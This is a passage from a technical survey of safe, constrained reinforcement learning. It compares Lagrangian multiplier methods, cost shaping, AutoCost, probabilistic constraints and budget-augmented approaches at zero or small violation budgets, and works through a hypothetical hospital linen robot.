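*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared the multiplier network with a single multiplier on six tasks. Costs were 0 or 1, and the constraint limited the discounted cost from each state to at most 0.1. The table gives the average return, then the percentage of time steps with a violation after training.

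| Task | Single multiplier | Multiplier network |
|---|---|---|
| Running with a speed limit | 897, 27.17% | 979, 1.07% |
| Balancing a pole | 232, 0.03% | 214, 0.02% |
| Flying along a path | 241, 5.77% | 218, 6.33% |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | 12.28, 2.47% | 9.66, 1.84% |
| Pushing a cube with an arm | 0.77, 6.28% | 0.92, 3.48% |
| Driving in traffic | 0.74, 1.85% | 0.69, 0.66% |

The network had fewer violations in five tasks, but neither method reached zero in any of them. Performance depended heavily on the multiplier's learning rate, especially for the network. Zhang and colleagues recommend a rate far below the policy's and warn of numerical problems where λ(s) tends to infinity.

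They chose the limit of 0.1 because a violation that is certain to happen within the next 100 steps would exceed it. But an unlikely violation can stay under the limit. The linen robot's shortcut has an expected cost of only 0.01, so the robot would be allowed to take it in every run.

### A safety index that can be negative

Safe Set Actor-Critic, introduced by Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the usual cost of 0 or 1. Ma and colleagues argue that the agent receives this cost only after an accident, so it must keep having accidents to remember what is dangerous.

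Their alternative is a safety index φ, a hand-designed measure of danger that rises before an accident. For avoiding an obstacle at distance D, it is

φ = σ + D_min^n − D^n − kḊ,

where D_min is the smallest safe distance, Ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes, and σ, n and k are positive constants. The experiments used σ = 0.04, n = 2 and k = 1. With D_min = 0.5, a robot at distance 1 that approaches at speed 0.5 has φ = −0.21. At speed 1 it has φ = 0.29, which signals danger although the robot is still at twice the minimum distance.

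The constraint applies to every step from a state s to the next state s′:

φ(s′) − max(φ(s) − η, 0) ≤ 0.

The constraint requires that the index not rise above zero from a safe state, and that it fall by at least η or to zero from a dangerous state. The experiments set η to 0, so from a dangerous state the index only had to avoid rising. One network learns from observed transitions to predict the left side of this constraint for each action, and a multiplier network enforces the constraint.

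The left side can be negative, so the multipliers can decrease again. Since the constraint applies to each step separately, safe steps still cannot offset unsafe ones. Ma and colleagues also assume that from every starting state some action satisfies the constraint with a strict inequality, which is a version of Slater's condition for each state. They restored the margin by changing the constraint, which requires designing a suitable index.

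In four Safety Gym tasks, the policies had a few violations early in training and none once trained. CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, trained with a limit of zero on the original cost, continued to violate it at a low rate. Some of them earned more reward, partly by driving straight through hazards.

In a simulated left turn at a busy junction, a cost rate of about 0.5 per cent remained. Ma and colleagues traced it to other vehicles that occasionally hit the car after it had stopped. If no action by the car could have prevented those collisions, a zero budget was infeasible there and the assumption about a safe action was false.

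### ALaM

The augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM), which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, combines the quadratic penalty with a multiplier for each state. Let F(s) be the discounted cost from state s under the current policy. At a zero budget, each round works as follows:

1. Improve the policy on the return minus the average over states of λ(s)F(s) + (ρ/2)F(s)².
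2. Compute a target for every sampled state, λ(s) + ρF(s).
3. Train the multiplier network to match these targets by minimising the squared error.
4. Multiply ρ by 1.01 if the root-mean-square violation exceeds 1/ρ, up to a maximum of 5.

The third step replaces the gradient ascent of *Feasible Actor-Critic*, which changes the network's weights without controlling how far the multiplier moves at each state. Even at a zero budget, training the network on one state can lower its output at another. ALaM's targets counteract this forgetting. If a state currently has no cost, its target is its current multiplier, so training on that state preserves the existing penalty.

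The convergence theorem states that the multipliers converge, in a weak sense, to an optimal dual solution. It assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, the return is bounded and concave, the costs are bounded and convex, and both the return and the costs are continuous in the policy. The networks must represent all functions exactly, and each multiplier function must be square-integrable (the integral of its square over the states is finite). The theorem does not list Slater's condition as an assumption, but its proof assumes that an optimal multiplier exists, because it works by showing that the distance to that multiplier never increases.

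Zhang and colleagues rely on convexity to guarantee a saddle point, which would supply that multiplier, but convexity is not enough at a zero budget. If the robot's speed v incurs a deterministic cost of v² and earns a return of 8 + 2v, the return is concave, the cost is convex, and both are bounded and continuous. Every listed condition holds, yet the multiplier grows without bound. The theorem's claim about multipliers therefore fails, although the policy still converges to the safe crawl.

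Square-integrability can fail even if every state has a finite threshold. Suppose the starting state is a number s between 0 and 1, the extra return from speed v is 2v, and the cost is sv. The threshold at s is then 2/s, and the integral of its square is infinite. Zhang and colleagues argue that a neural network on a bounded state space is bounded and hence square-integrable. That is true of every network during training, but the function it would have to approach is neither bounded nor square-integrable. With ρ = 5, λ(s) takes about 40 updates to reach its threshold at s = 0.1 and about 4,000 at s = 0.01.

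The practical algorithm also departs from the theory by adding up costs of 0 or 1. With deterministic dynamics, a tiny change in the policy can then add a whole violation, and F is neither continuous nor convex in general.

Zhang and colleagues combined ALaM with soft actor-critic and tested it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 4 million steps per run. They compared it with seven other methods, including a single multiplier, a PID controller, an earlier augmented Lagrangian and the network from *Feasible Actor-Critic*. ALaM had the best combination of high return and low cost, averaged over the tasks and the last tenth of training. A version that used gradient ascent instead of targets oscillated more and performed worse, which suggests that the quadratic penalty alone does not explain the improvement.

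None of these runs had a zero budget. Zhang and colleagues relaxed the constraint to F(s) ≤ 0.1 by default to avoid overly cautious policies, and this limit too would let the linen robot take the shortcut every time. If the limit were zero, a violation of 0.01 would be too small to trigger an increase in ρ, since 1/ρ is never below 0.2. Even at the maximum of ρ = 5, λ would rise by only 0.05 per update and need 4,000 updates to reach 200. The algorithm updates its multiplier network once every 200 policy updates, so this would take 800,000 policy updates, assuming the network matched every target exactly.

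## Denser costs built from the automaton or learned by search

A multiplier reacts only to costs that the agent has already incurred, and the linen robot incurs none in 99 out of 100 trips on the shortcut. A designer can instead change the cost so that the learner gets a signal before a violation. The automaton can provide this signal, because its state can show how close a run is to breaking the rule. Another approach is to search for a helpful extra cost by trial and error.

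### Three functions and an extra input

Quint and colleagues build their cost from three functions, applied one after the other at every step:

1. The translation function turns what just happened in the environment into one of a few symbols. For the linen robot these could be "wash", "enter ward" and "other".
2. The recognizer advances the automaton by that symbol and returns its new state.
3. The cost assignment gives each automaton state a number, usually positive for violation states and zero for the rest.

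The translation function lets a small automaton track a complicated environment. For a rule about the video game Breakout, for example, it measures the distance between the ball and the paddle in the image and outputs a symbol for "too far left", "too far right" or neither.

The learner's networks also receive the automaton's state as an input, as in the product MDP.

A cost that is nonzero only at a violation still makes learning difficult. Quint and colleagues point out that a penalty large enough to make violations rare can push the agent into needless caution early in training, which slows exploration. They therefore add a second term. If the automaton moves from state q to state q′, the new cost is

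c′ = G(q′) + β(γΦ(q′) − Φ(q)),

where G is the cost assignment, β scales the added term and Φ is a "potential" that measures danger:

Φ(q) = (1/2)^(expected steps from q to a violation / baseline).

An automaton state one baseline away from a violation has Φ = 0.5, and a state four baselines away has Φ = (1/2)⁴ = 0.0625. With β = γ = 1, moving from the safer state to the more dangerous one adds 0.4375 to the cost, and moving back subtracts the same amount. The learner estimates the expected times from its own runs and updates them between episodes.

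Quint and colleagues set the baseline to the episode length divided by the cost limit, which gives 40 steps for a 1,000-step episode with a limit of 25. As the limit approaches zero, the baseline grows and Φ approaches 1 in every state with a finite expected time, so the differences between these states that provide the signal shrink toward zero. At a limit of zero the baseline is undefined, and a designer would have to choose it by hand. This may not matter much, since they found that the method works with different choices.

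The linen robot's automaton stays in "unwashed" all the way to the ward door, so Φ is the same on the shortcut and in the back corridor. To distinguish them, the designer would need to add a state such as "unwashed, at the door". The expected time to a violation is also infinite if a run may end without one, which would make Φ zero even at the door. The formula suits rules that an agent breaks repeatedly. For rare violations, the designer would have to replace the expected time with another measure, such as the probability of a violation.

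### Why the ranking survives but the budget moves

The added term has the form of potential-based shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, showed that adding such a term to the reward preserves the optimal policy. It also showed that other added terms may change the optimal policy without further assumptions about the MDP.

The reason is that the terms cancel along a run. Over H steps, the discounted sum of γΦ(q′) − Φ(q) is

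γ^H Φ(q_H) − Φ(q₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(q₀) remains, whatever the agent did. The automaton begins every episode in the same state, so all policies gain or lose the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) prove this for problems with several objectives in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Shaping one objective shifts its value by −Φ(s₀) for every policy, where s₀ is the starting state, so the set of Pareto-optimal policies does not change. These are the policies that no other policy beats on one objective without losing on another. In one test, a submarine balanced travel time against the value of the treasure it found. The learner found the same ten Pareto-optimal policies with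 a helpful potential, a misleading one and none, though the helpful potential sped up learning and the misleading one slowed it down.

A budget is a fixed number, however, so it has to move with the costs. With the final potential set to zero, the shaped expected cost is

J_C′(π) = J_C(π) − βΦ(q₀),

and the constraint J_C(π) ≤ 0 becomes J_C′(π) ≤ −βΦ(q₀). Suppose β = 1 and the robot starts with Φ = 0.0625. The safe route then has a shaped cost of −0.0625 and the shortcut has −0.0525. If the designer leaves the budget at zero, both routes satisfy it, and so does any policy with a violation probability of up to 6.25 per cent. With the correct budget of −0.0625, only the safe route qualifies.

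Shaped costs can be negative, but they do not restore the safety margin, because no policy can have a shaped cost below the adjusted budget of −0.0625. The Lagrangian is unchanged, so the threshold multiplier remains 200. Dual ascent does not improve either, because each batch's measured cost, after the adjustment, is the same as in the original problem. Shaping can help only the critic and the policy, by giving them a signal earlier in the run.

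Three details can spoil the cancellation:

- The final potential may not be zero. A robot that idles until the episode ends finishes in "unwashed" and keeps its potential of 0.0625, so its total shaped cost is 0 instead of −0.0625. The adjusted budget would then classify a harmless robot as unsafe. Mannion and colleagues recommend a potential of zero in all final states, or an additional last state with zero potential.
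- The potential changes during training as the learner updates its estimates. It stays fixed within each episode, so the terms still cancel, but the designer has to adjust the budget whenever Φ(q₀) changes.
- Many implementations compare the undiscounted cost of an episode with the limit, while the shaping term contains γ. At γ = 0.99, each step that the robot waits at a door with Φ = 0.5 then adds 0.99 · 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005. After 200 steps, waiting next to the danger has offset one whole violation.

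A simple way to avoid all three problems in the multiplier is to update it from the original cost and use the shaped cost only to train the policy. The policy's objective still requires the final potential to be zero. If λ is fixed, there is no budget to adjust, and the constant shift has no effect.

Other methods do not change the total cost. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) shapes only the reward, using the robot's target and comfort requirements, and leaves the safety constraint unchanged. This preserves the constrained optimum without changing the budget, but gives no early warning of danger. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) learns from recorded runs that a monitor stopped at the first violation, and spreads its cost over the steps that led to it. If the redistributed costs of each run still add up to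 the original total, a budget of zero needs no adjustment. *TraCeS* (2025) also learns which steps were responsible for a violation, using labels that apply only to whole runs.

### Results at positive limits

Quint and colleagues tested the automaton state as an extra input to PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25. The automaton tracked the distance to the nearest hazard in ten levels. They report reward and cost as fractions of unconstrained PPO's, averaged over the last 25 training episodes. The table shows six of the 12 tasks.

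| Task | Return, original input | Return, with automaton state | Violations, original input | Violations, with automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal1 | 0.918 | 0.750 | 0.925 | 0.427 |
| Point-Goal2 | 0.021 | 0.195 | 0.062 | 0.083 |
| Point-Push2 | 0.670 | 0.938 | 0.295 | 0.173 |
| Car-Goal1 | 0.803 | 0.825 | 0.475 | 0.295 |
| Car-Button2 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.147 |
| Car-Push2 | 0.025 | 0.256 | 0.115 | 0.086 |

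The clearest benefit came during training, when the total cost was lower in 11 of the 12 tasks. Results for the final policies were more mixed. Violations fell in nine tasks and return rose in seven, but both improved in only four. Quint and colleagues count six tasks in which their method was at least as good on both measures, which matches the table if "cost" means the total over training instead of the final violations. In Point-Goal1, violations fell by half, but return also fell by about a sixth.

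The agent already received the hazard sensor readings as input, so the automaton only summarised them. An automaton might help more with a rule about the past, such as the linen robot's.

These 12 comparisons do not involve the shaped cost. Quint and colleagues tested shaping in Safety Gym with fixed penalties. It improved the return at a given cost only when the penalty was small and the cost was high, not at the low costs closest to a zero budget.

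Experiments in three Atari games combined the automaton state with fixed penalties and tried each setting with and without shaping. One rule forbade jittering left and right ("dithering"), and another forbade moving in the same direction four times in a row. In Breakout, the best setting cut violations of the four-in-a-row rule from 13.59 to 0.45 per 100 steps, while the average score rose from 272 to 297. In Space Invaders, dithering fell from 0.53 to 0.00. Shaping was part of the safest setting for only three of the eight combinations of game and rule, and in one of those the ordinary agent already had no violations.

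All the constrained runs in the physics simulator MuJoCo used shaping, so they do not show what it contributed. A simulated robot arm learned to stay within a force limit without any violations and did its task slightly better than before. Even the largest penalty left a running robot with 17 dithering violations per episode, down from 83, and its reward fell from 1,555 to 639.

None of the Safety Gym runs had a cost limit of zero. When the limit is zero, Quint and colleagues recommend blocking actions instead of assigning them a cost. *SB-TRPO* describes the zero-cost problem as "significantly under-explored" in model-free safe reinforcement learning.

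### AutoCost

He et al. did use a cost limit of zero. After CPO and PPO-Lagrangian failed to reach it with the original cost, they tried several costs based on d, the distance to the nearest hazard or obstacle.

| Cost per step | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Distance lost, or 0 if the robot moved away | No violations, poor reward | Almost no violations, satisfactory reward |
| Distance lost, negative if the robot moved away | Violations remain | Violations remain |
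| 1 if the robot did not move away, otherwise 0 | No violations, very poor reward | Almost no violations, very poor reward |

The cost in the second row is a pure potential difference, so its sum over an episode is the starting distance minus the final distance. A limit of zero therefore requires only that the robot end up no closer to a hazard than it began, and the robot can drive through any number of hazards on the way. He et al. conclude that a cost must not be negative if the limit is zero.

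Since none of these costs combined zero violations with good reward for both algorithms, they automated the design. AutoCost adds an "intrinsic" cost to the original one. A neural network with only 41 parameters computes it from the eight sensor readings that detect hazards or obstacles. An evolutionary search then finds the parameters:

1. Create 50 random candidates.
2. For each candidate, train one agent with CPO and another with PPO-Lagrangian on the sum of the two costs, with a limit of zero.
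3. Rank the candidates by their agents' average original cost and keep the best 10 per cent. If more than 10 per cent have no violations, keep those with the highest reward.
4. Create the next generation by adding random noise to the survivors' parameters or rescaling them.

The search used a single task, in which a simple mobile robot had to reach goals without entering hazard zones. No candidate in the first generation led to zero violations, but more and more did in later generations. The search took 54 hours, compared with about 4 hours for an ordinary training run. Each generation required 100 training runs, with violations occurring during those runs, so the search is practical only in simulation.

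The best candidate, used as a second cost, brought both algorithms to zero violations in the four tasks with the simple robot, though they earned less reward than before. The search had not used three of those tasks, which involved pushing a box or avoiding solid pillars. Both algorithms also reached zero violations with a car. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian succeeded, because CPO never earned meaningful reward, with or without the added cost.

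The evolved cost is high in a ring around each hazard, so it mostly acts as a wider safety distance. A hand-designed margin three times the normal size also eliminated violations, but the evolved cost led to much higher reward. When the evolved cost was used without the original cost, there were fewer violations than with the original cost alone, but still some.

### How an added cost changes the constraint

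The linen robot example shows how much a nonnegative extra cost can speed up dual ascent. Suppose the designer adds a cost of 0.1 whenever the robot passes the ward door unwashed. Every trip on the shortcut now incurs a cost, and the shortcut's expected cost rises from 0.01 to 0.11. This lowers the threshold multiplier from 200 to 2/0.11, or about 18. With η = 0.05, the multiplier rises by 0.0055 per update instead of 0.0005, so it reaches the threshold after about 3,300 updates instead of 400,000. The robot breaks the rule about 660 times instead of 80,000.

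A potential cannot have this effect. It would charge 0.1 at the door and refund it afterwards, leaving the shortcut's total cost at 0.01.

The added cost gives a faster signal but changes the constraint. If the added cost is never negative, a policy with a combined cost of zero also has an original cost of zero, so no unsafe policy becomes acceptable, but some safe policies no longer qualify. In the robot's building, the best safe route avoids the door, so the optimum does not change. If that route also passed the door, at a time when nobody could jostle the robot, it would have a cost of 0.1 as well. No useful policy would then meet the limit, and the threshold between the two routes would be 200 again, because their costs would differ by only 0.01.

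AutoCost makes its own constraint impossible to satisfy. Its network ends in a sigmoid, whose output is always above zero, so every policy has a positive combined cost. In the AutoCost experiments, the combined cost never reached the limit, even though the violations stopped. Dual ascent would therefore raise the multiplier forever. A negative limit has the same effect on the multiplier, but the policy can also learn from the evolved cost which places to avoid. This probably explains why the evolved cost worked with PPO-Lagrangian and the negative limit did not. The resulting policy is a cautious compromise between reward and distance from hazards, and it is not guaranteed to be the best safe policy.

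Designers have long built in such caution. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) adds a term to the cost so that its algorithm, CPO, constrains an upper bound on the true cost, as a safety factor against approximation errors. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model writes the cost function and is told to be "a little more conservative" and to count near-violations as unsafe. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* instead adds a cost near places where the agent has incurred high costs before. It raises this added cost when the critic underestimates danger and lowers it when the critic overestimates danger, so the constraint need not stay tighter than necessary.

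AutoCost would need two changes for the ward rule. Its network reads only hazard sensors, so it would assign the same cost to a washed robot at the ward door as to an unwashed one. Adding the automaton's state as an input would fix that. The selection step is harder to fix because it relies on measured violations. Suppose both of a candidate's agents always take the shortcut, and the designer tests each for 50 runs. The chance that neither breaks the rule is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. In a generation of 50 such candidates, about 18 would show no violations. The search would then choose among the apparently safe candidates by reward, so it would prefer the shortcut to the safe route.

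## Small positive budgets

A designer can raise the budget in the constraint J_C(π) ≤ 0 from 0 to a small δ > 0, instead of changing the left side with an extra cost. If some policy never violates the rule, its expected cost is 0, which is δ below the new budget. Slater's condition then holds with a safety margin of δ and the standard theorems apply, although many of their error bounds grow as δ shrinks.

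With δ = 0.001, the linen robot's best policy takes the shortcut in 10 per cent of runs, earns 8.2 on average and uses up the whole allowance. In a million runs, it takes the shortcut 100,000 times and breaks the rule about 1,000 times. It earns 200,000 more than it would on the safe route, or 200 per breach, which equals the threshold multiplier.

A positive budget also helps the robot that chooses its speed at the ward door. At δ = 0.001 it can move at a speed of √0.001, or about 0.03, and a finite multiplier of about 32 is optimal. In the variant with the lift, a positive budget also removes the duality gap, but it raises the best return from 8 to more than 9, because any positive δ, however small, lets the robot move fast enough to catch the lift. It can't do that with a budget of zero, so a tiny budget is not always a close approximation to a zero budget.

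In dual ascent, the multiplier can now fall, but only very slowly. In the earlier example, the robot enters the ward in half of its runs early in training, and a step size of 50 drives λ to 2,500 within 100 updates. With δ = 0.001, each update without a violation lowers λ by 0.05, so getting back to 200 takes 46,000 updates. λ also still climbs slowly when the robot takes the shortcut. At a step size of 0.05, it needs about 444,000 updates to reach 200, compared with 400,000 at a budget of zero.

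The margin equals δ only if zero risk is achievable. Under the fixed exploration noise described earlier, the lowest possible risk is 0.0005. A budget of 0.001 leaves a margin of 0.0005, and a budget of 0.0001 is still infeasible.

### From an expected cost to a probability

The same policies have zero cost whether the designer counts a breach once, at every later step or with a discount, so the choice doesn't matter when the budget is zero. With a positive budget, this choice determines how many breaches the robot may commit.

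If the cost is 1 when the robot enters "violated" and 0 afterwards, δ is the largest permitted violation probability. If the cost is 1 for every step the robot spends in "violated", a breach with 100 steps left has a total cost of 100, so the same δ permits a hundredth as many such breaches. Discounting reduces the cost of later breaches, so δ permits more of them. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 500 is discounted to 0.0066. The table shows the highest violation probability that a budget of 0.001 permits if all breaches are of one kind.

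| Charging rule | Breach | Cost of the breach | Highest violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on entry | At any time | 1 | 0.001 |
| Every step in "violated" | 100 steps before the end | 100 | 0.00001 |
| Once, discounted at 0.99 | At step 200 | 0.13 | 0.0075 |
| Once, discounted at 0.99 | At step 500 | 0.0066 | 0.15 |
| Once, discounted at 0.99 | At step 688 or later | Less than 0.001 | 1 |

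In the last row, the robot could break the rule in every run and still meet its budget. A designer who must discount can limit the risk by fixing a horizon T. The probability of a breach by step T is at most δ/γ^T, so keeping it to 0.001 over 200 steps requires a discounted budget of about 0.00013. Counting every step of a breach also favors policies that delay breaches, because a later breach adds fewer steps to the total.

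If staff return the automaton to "unwashed" after each breach, one run can contain several. Markov's inequality covers this case. A run with at least k breaches contributes at least k to the total, so

P(at least k breaches) ≤ E[number of breaches] / k ≤ δ/k.

With a budget of δ = 0.001, Markov's inequality implies that at most 1 run in 1,000 contains any violation and at most 1 in 5,000 contains five or more. The share of runs with any violation may be much lower if violations come in clusters. For the usual benchmark budget of 25, the bound on the chance of any violation exceeds 1 and so is uninformative, but the inequality still limits the share of runs with a cost of 100 or more to a quarter.

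### Testing a claim of one in a thousand

Test runs alone can support a claim that the risk is at most δ, but not a claim that it is zero. If the true violation probability were δ, n runs would all be clean with probability (1 − δ)^n, or about e^(−δn). This falls to 5 per cent at n ≈ 3/δ, which is 3,000 runs for δ = 0.001. Belzner and Wirsing's Bayesian formula, which gives a confidence of 1 − (1 − δ)^(n+1) after n clean runs, yields nearly the same number. One violation during the test raises the requirement to about 4,700 runs, and two raise it to about 6,300.

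The robot's optimal policy uses its full allowance, so it has only a 5 per cent chance of passing this test by completing 3,000 runs without a breach. A policy with a tenth of that risk passes 74 per cent of the time, but it takes the shortcut in only 1 run in 100 and has a return of 8.02, which loses most of the gain from the positive budget. A designer who needs evidence that a policy meets the budget δ therefore has to train it for a budget well below δ.

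Belzner and Wirsing also use the confidence during training. Their learner focuses on the return when the confidence that the policy meets the required probability is high enough, and on the constraint otherwise. With a required probability of 1, the confidence would never be high enough for the learner to focus on the return.

### Replacing a probability with an average

Many safety requirements start as the condition that the agent must stay in a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is not written as a sum of per-step rewards, which is the form standard policy gradient formulas apply to. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) therefore replace it with the average probability of being safe at each step.

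With the same δ, limiting the average share of unsafe steps is a weaker requirement than limiting the probability of any unsafe step. In 100-step episodes, an average unsafe share of 0.001 allows an average of 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, so 1 episode in 10 could contain one. Paternain and colleagues bound the probability by δ by tightening the limit on the average share to δ/N, where N is the number of steps. The expected number of unsafe steps is then at most δ, so the probability of having any is also at most δ.

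They lose return and sometimes feasibility. Suppose each breach leaves the robot in an unsafe state for 50 steps. A shortcut run then has 0.5 unsafe steps on average, so with δ = 0.001 the robot may take the shortcut in only 1 run in 500. Its return is 8.004, while the original requirement allows 8.2. The theorem also assumes that a policy exists with a violation probability of at most δ/N, which is 1 in 100,000 for 100 steps. To prove strong duality, Paternain and colleagues add Slater's condition, which requires a slightly safer policy to exist.

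For tasks with discounting, the guarantee holds only up to a chosen time T, and the assumed policy must have a violation probability of at most γ^T(1 − γ)δ. At γ = 0.95, T = 100 and δ = 0.001, that is about 3 in 10 million. The linen robot meets even this condition because its safe route has no risk. But at δ = 0, the tightened constraint again has no margin.

An automaton makes the relaxation unnecessary, because the expected value of its one-off cost is already the violation probability.

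In an experiment by Paternain and colleagues, an agent steered around five obstacles, with a required safety probability of 0.999 for each. The learned multipliers ranged from 1.128 for the easiest obstacle to 2.835 for the hardest. Using the lowest multiplier for all five obstacles gave an unsafe policy, and using the highest reduced the reward. They report that the trained policy met the requirement, but they evaluated it 500 times at each checkpoint, a sixth of the number needed to support 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence. A policy with a risk of exactly 0.001 would complete 500 runs without a violation 61 per cent of the time. Five separate limits of 0.001 also allow a total risk of up to 0.005.

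Later papers disagree about whether to use the average. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives bounds indicating that constraining the probability directly should improve the trade-off between return and safety. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that the direct constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal is sparse. They instead used a cost for each step, with a smooth term that rises as the robot nears the edge of the safe set.

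The paper's appendix shows how discounting weakens the guarantee. With a nominal limit of δ, the violation probability can be as high as δκ, where κ is the average of γ^(−k) over the steps k of an episode. For 500 steps and γ = 0.99, κ is about 30, so a nominal limit of 0.001 guarantees only that the probability stays below about 0.03. Dividing the allowance by κ restores the original limit but makes the policy more cautious.

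Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a drone to dodge moving obstacles, then ran the policies on real hardware without further training. In the squatting task, their method violated the constraint less than PPO-Lagrangian and earned a similar reward. A fixed penalty with the right weight did about as well, but that weight varied greatly between tasks. These results support using the smoothed cost as a training signal, but they do not confirm the stated probabilities because the experiments did not meet the theory's conditions on sample size and step size.

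### Letting a price set the budget

A designer often has no principled reason to choose δ = 0.001 over 0.002. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the relaxation and charge it a price h(δ) for doing so. The problem becomes

maximise J_R(π) − h(δ) over π and δ, subject to J_C(π) ≤ δ.

At the solution, which they call a resilient equilibrium, a little more relaxation would cost as much as it would add to the return. For the robot, each unit of δ adds 200 to the return, up to δ = 0.01. If the price is αδ², the marginal price is 2αδ, and the two are equal at

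δ = 100/α.

A designer who wants δ = 0.001 must therefore set α = 100,000, and every finite α above 10,000 leaves a positive risk below 0.01. The risk stays positive because a quadratic penalty adds almost nothing for the first small violation. A linear penalty of more than 200 per unit would lead the robot to choose δ = 0, because it is the exact penalty from the finite problem.

*Every Sample Counts* (2026) describes the same limit for fine-tuning language models under constraints on individual samples. A quadratic penalty recovers the strict constraint only as its coefficient goes to infinity.

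Penalizing risk is more useful when zero risk is infeasible. Suppose the robot's charging point is next to the ward door, so that every policy has a risk of at least 0.001. With α = 1,000,000, the marginal penalty at that risk is 2,000, ten times the marginal reward from accepting more risk. The robot therefore accepts only the unavoidable 0.001, and the designer does not need to know that figure in advance.

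The theory also holds when no policy satisfies the original constraint strictly. Ding and colleagues require only that some combination of policy and relaxation does so, and the learner can usually create one by relaxing more. In a random problem with 20 states and five actions, a heavier penalty on relaxation led to less of it, as expected. In a larger task, a robot had to monitor two areas for longer than was possible and spend the rest of its time in a third. With the ordinary method, the robot ignored the third area, while with the resilient method it divided its time among all three.

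### When no fixed weight gives the right policy

At a positive budget, the optimal multiplier may not single out the right policy, as the robot's tie at λ = 200 showed. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same thing in a simple monitoring task.

An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible at a base between them. It earns 1 per step at the base, λ₁ per step in the first region and λ₂ per step in the second. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, the most the layout allows, and can satisfy at most one requirement. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent never leaves the corresponding region. If both weights equal 1, every policy scores the same. No choice of weights makes the correct policy,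 which chooses between the two available moves with equal probability, the only optimum.

Their remedy is to make the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for every value of λ. Once deployed, it keeps updating λ from what it observes, and its behaviour switches as λ changes.

Suppose the robot's λ starts at 200 and is updated after each run with a step size of 1. Each clean run lowers λ by 0.001, so the robot takes the shortcut until somebody jostles it into the ward, which happens after about 100 runs on average. The breach raises λ by 0.999, and the robot then keeps to the safe route for about 900 runs until λ is back at 200. Overall, it takes the shortcut in a tenth of its runs and breaks the rule about once in 1,000, as intended. But the shortcut runs come in unbroken stretches, so the risk on a particular day can be ten times the average.

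Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, if a strictly feasible policy exists, such behaviour satisfies the constraints in the long run with probability 1 and its average reward is close to optimal. In their largest test, an agent had to spend between 5 and 20 per cent of its time in each of four regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

With a budget of zero, the robot does not need this machinery, because λ never drops back below 200.

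### A budget that applies to every run

A limit on average cost also allows large differences between runs. In a simulated double pendulum, some policies trained with TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO pursued reward from some starting positions and safety from others, and met the limit only on average. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) instead requires the total cost to stay within the budget with probability 1.

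Their method adds the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d and, after a step with cost c, becomes

z′ = (z − c)/γ,

where dividing by γ accounts for discounting. As long as z is at least zero, the agent receives the ordinary reward. Once z is negative, it receives a penalty of −n at every step instead. (Sootla and colleagues write the problem as cost minimisation, so their n is positive.) The result is an ordinary MDP without a constraint, and any standard algorithm can solve it. Because the policy sees z, it can become more careful as the budget runs out.

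With an infinite penalty, every policy that earns a finite return respects the budget in almost every run, whether or not Slater's condition holds. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values for a finite penalty n converge to those of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows, but they do not prove that any particular n is large enough.

A small budget means something different here than it does when the budget limits an average. Each breach by the linen robot counts as 1 against the budget, so any budget below 1, whether 0 or 0.001, forbids the shortcut entirely. The best return is 8 instead of 8.2.

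As the budget approaches zero, z also becomes redundant. Without discounting, it keeps its initial value until the first breach and is negative afterwards, and the automaton's state already shows whether a breach has occurred. The method then amounts to a fixed penalty n on every step in "violated". To make the shortcut unattractive, the penalties after a breach have to total about 200, so n = 2 is enough if 100 steps remain, but n must be about 200 if only one remains. In the double pendulum task, however, raising n to 10,000 produced more runs with unusually high costs than n = 100 did, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

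The code divides each cost by the budget, so a budget of exactly zero causes a division by zero. If the cost can only be 0 or 1, a budget of 0.5 avoids the error and expresses the same rule.

The Car Goal comparison in Safety Gym shows how much the choice of constraint matters. A car had to reach a goal close to a fixed hazard, and each step it spent in the hazard added to the cost. The figures come from training. The CVaR variant limits the average cost of the worst 1 per cent of runs.

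| Method | Return | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without a constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID multiplier | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

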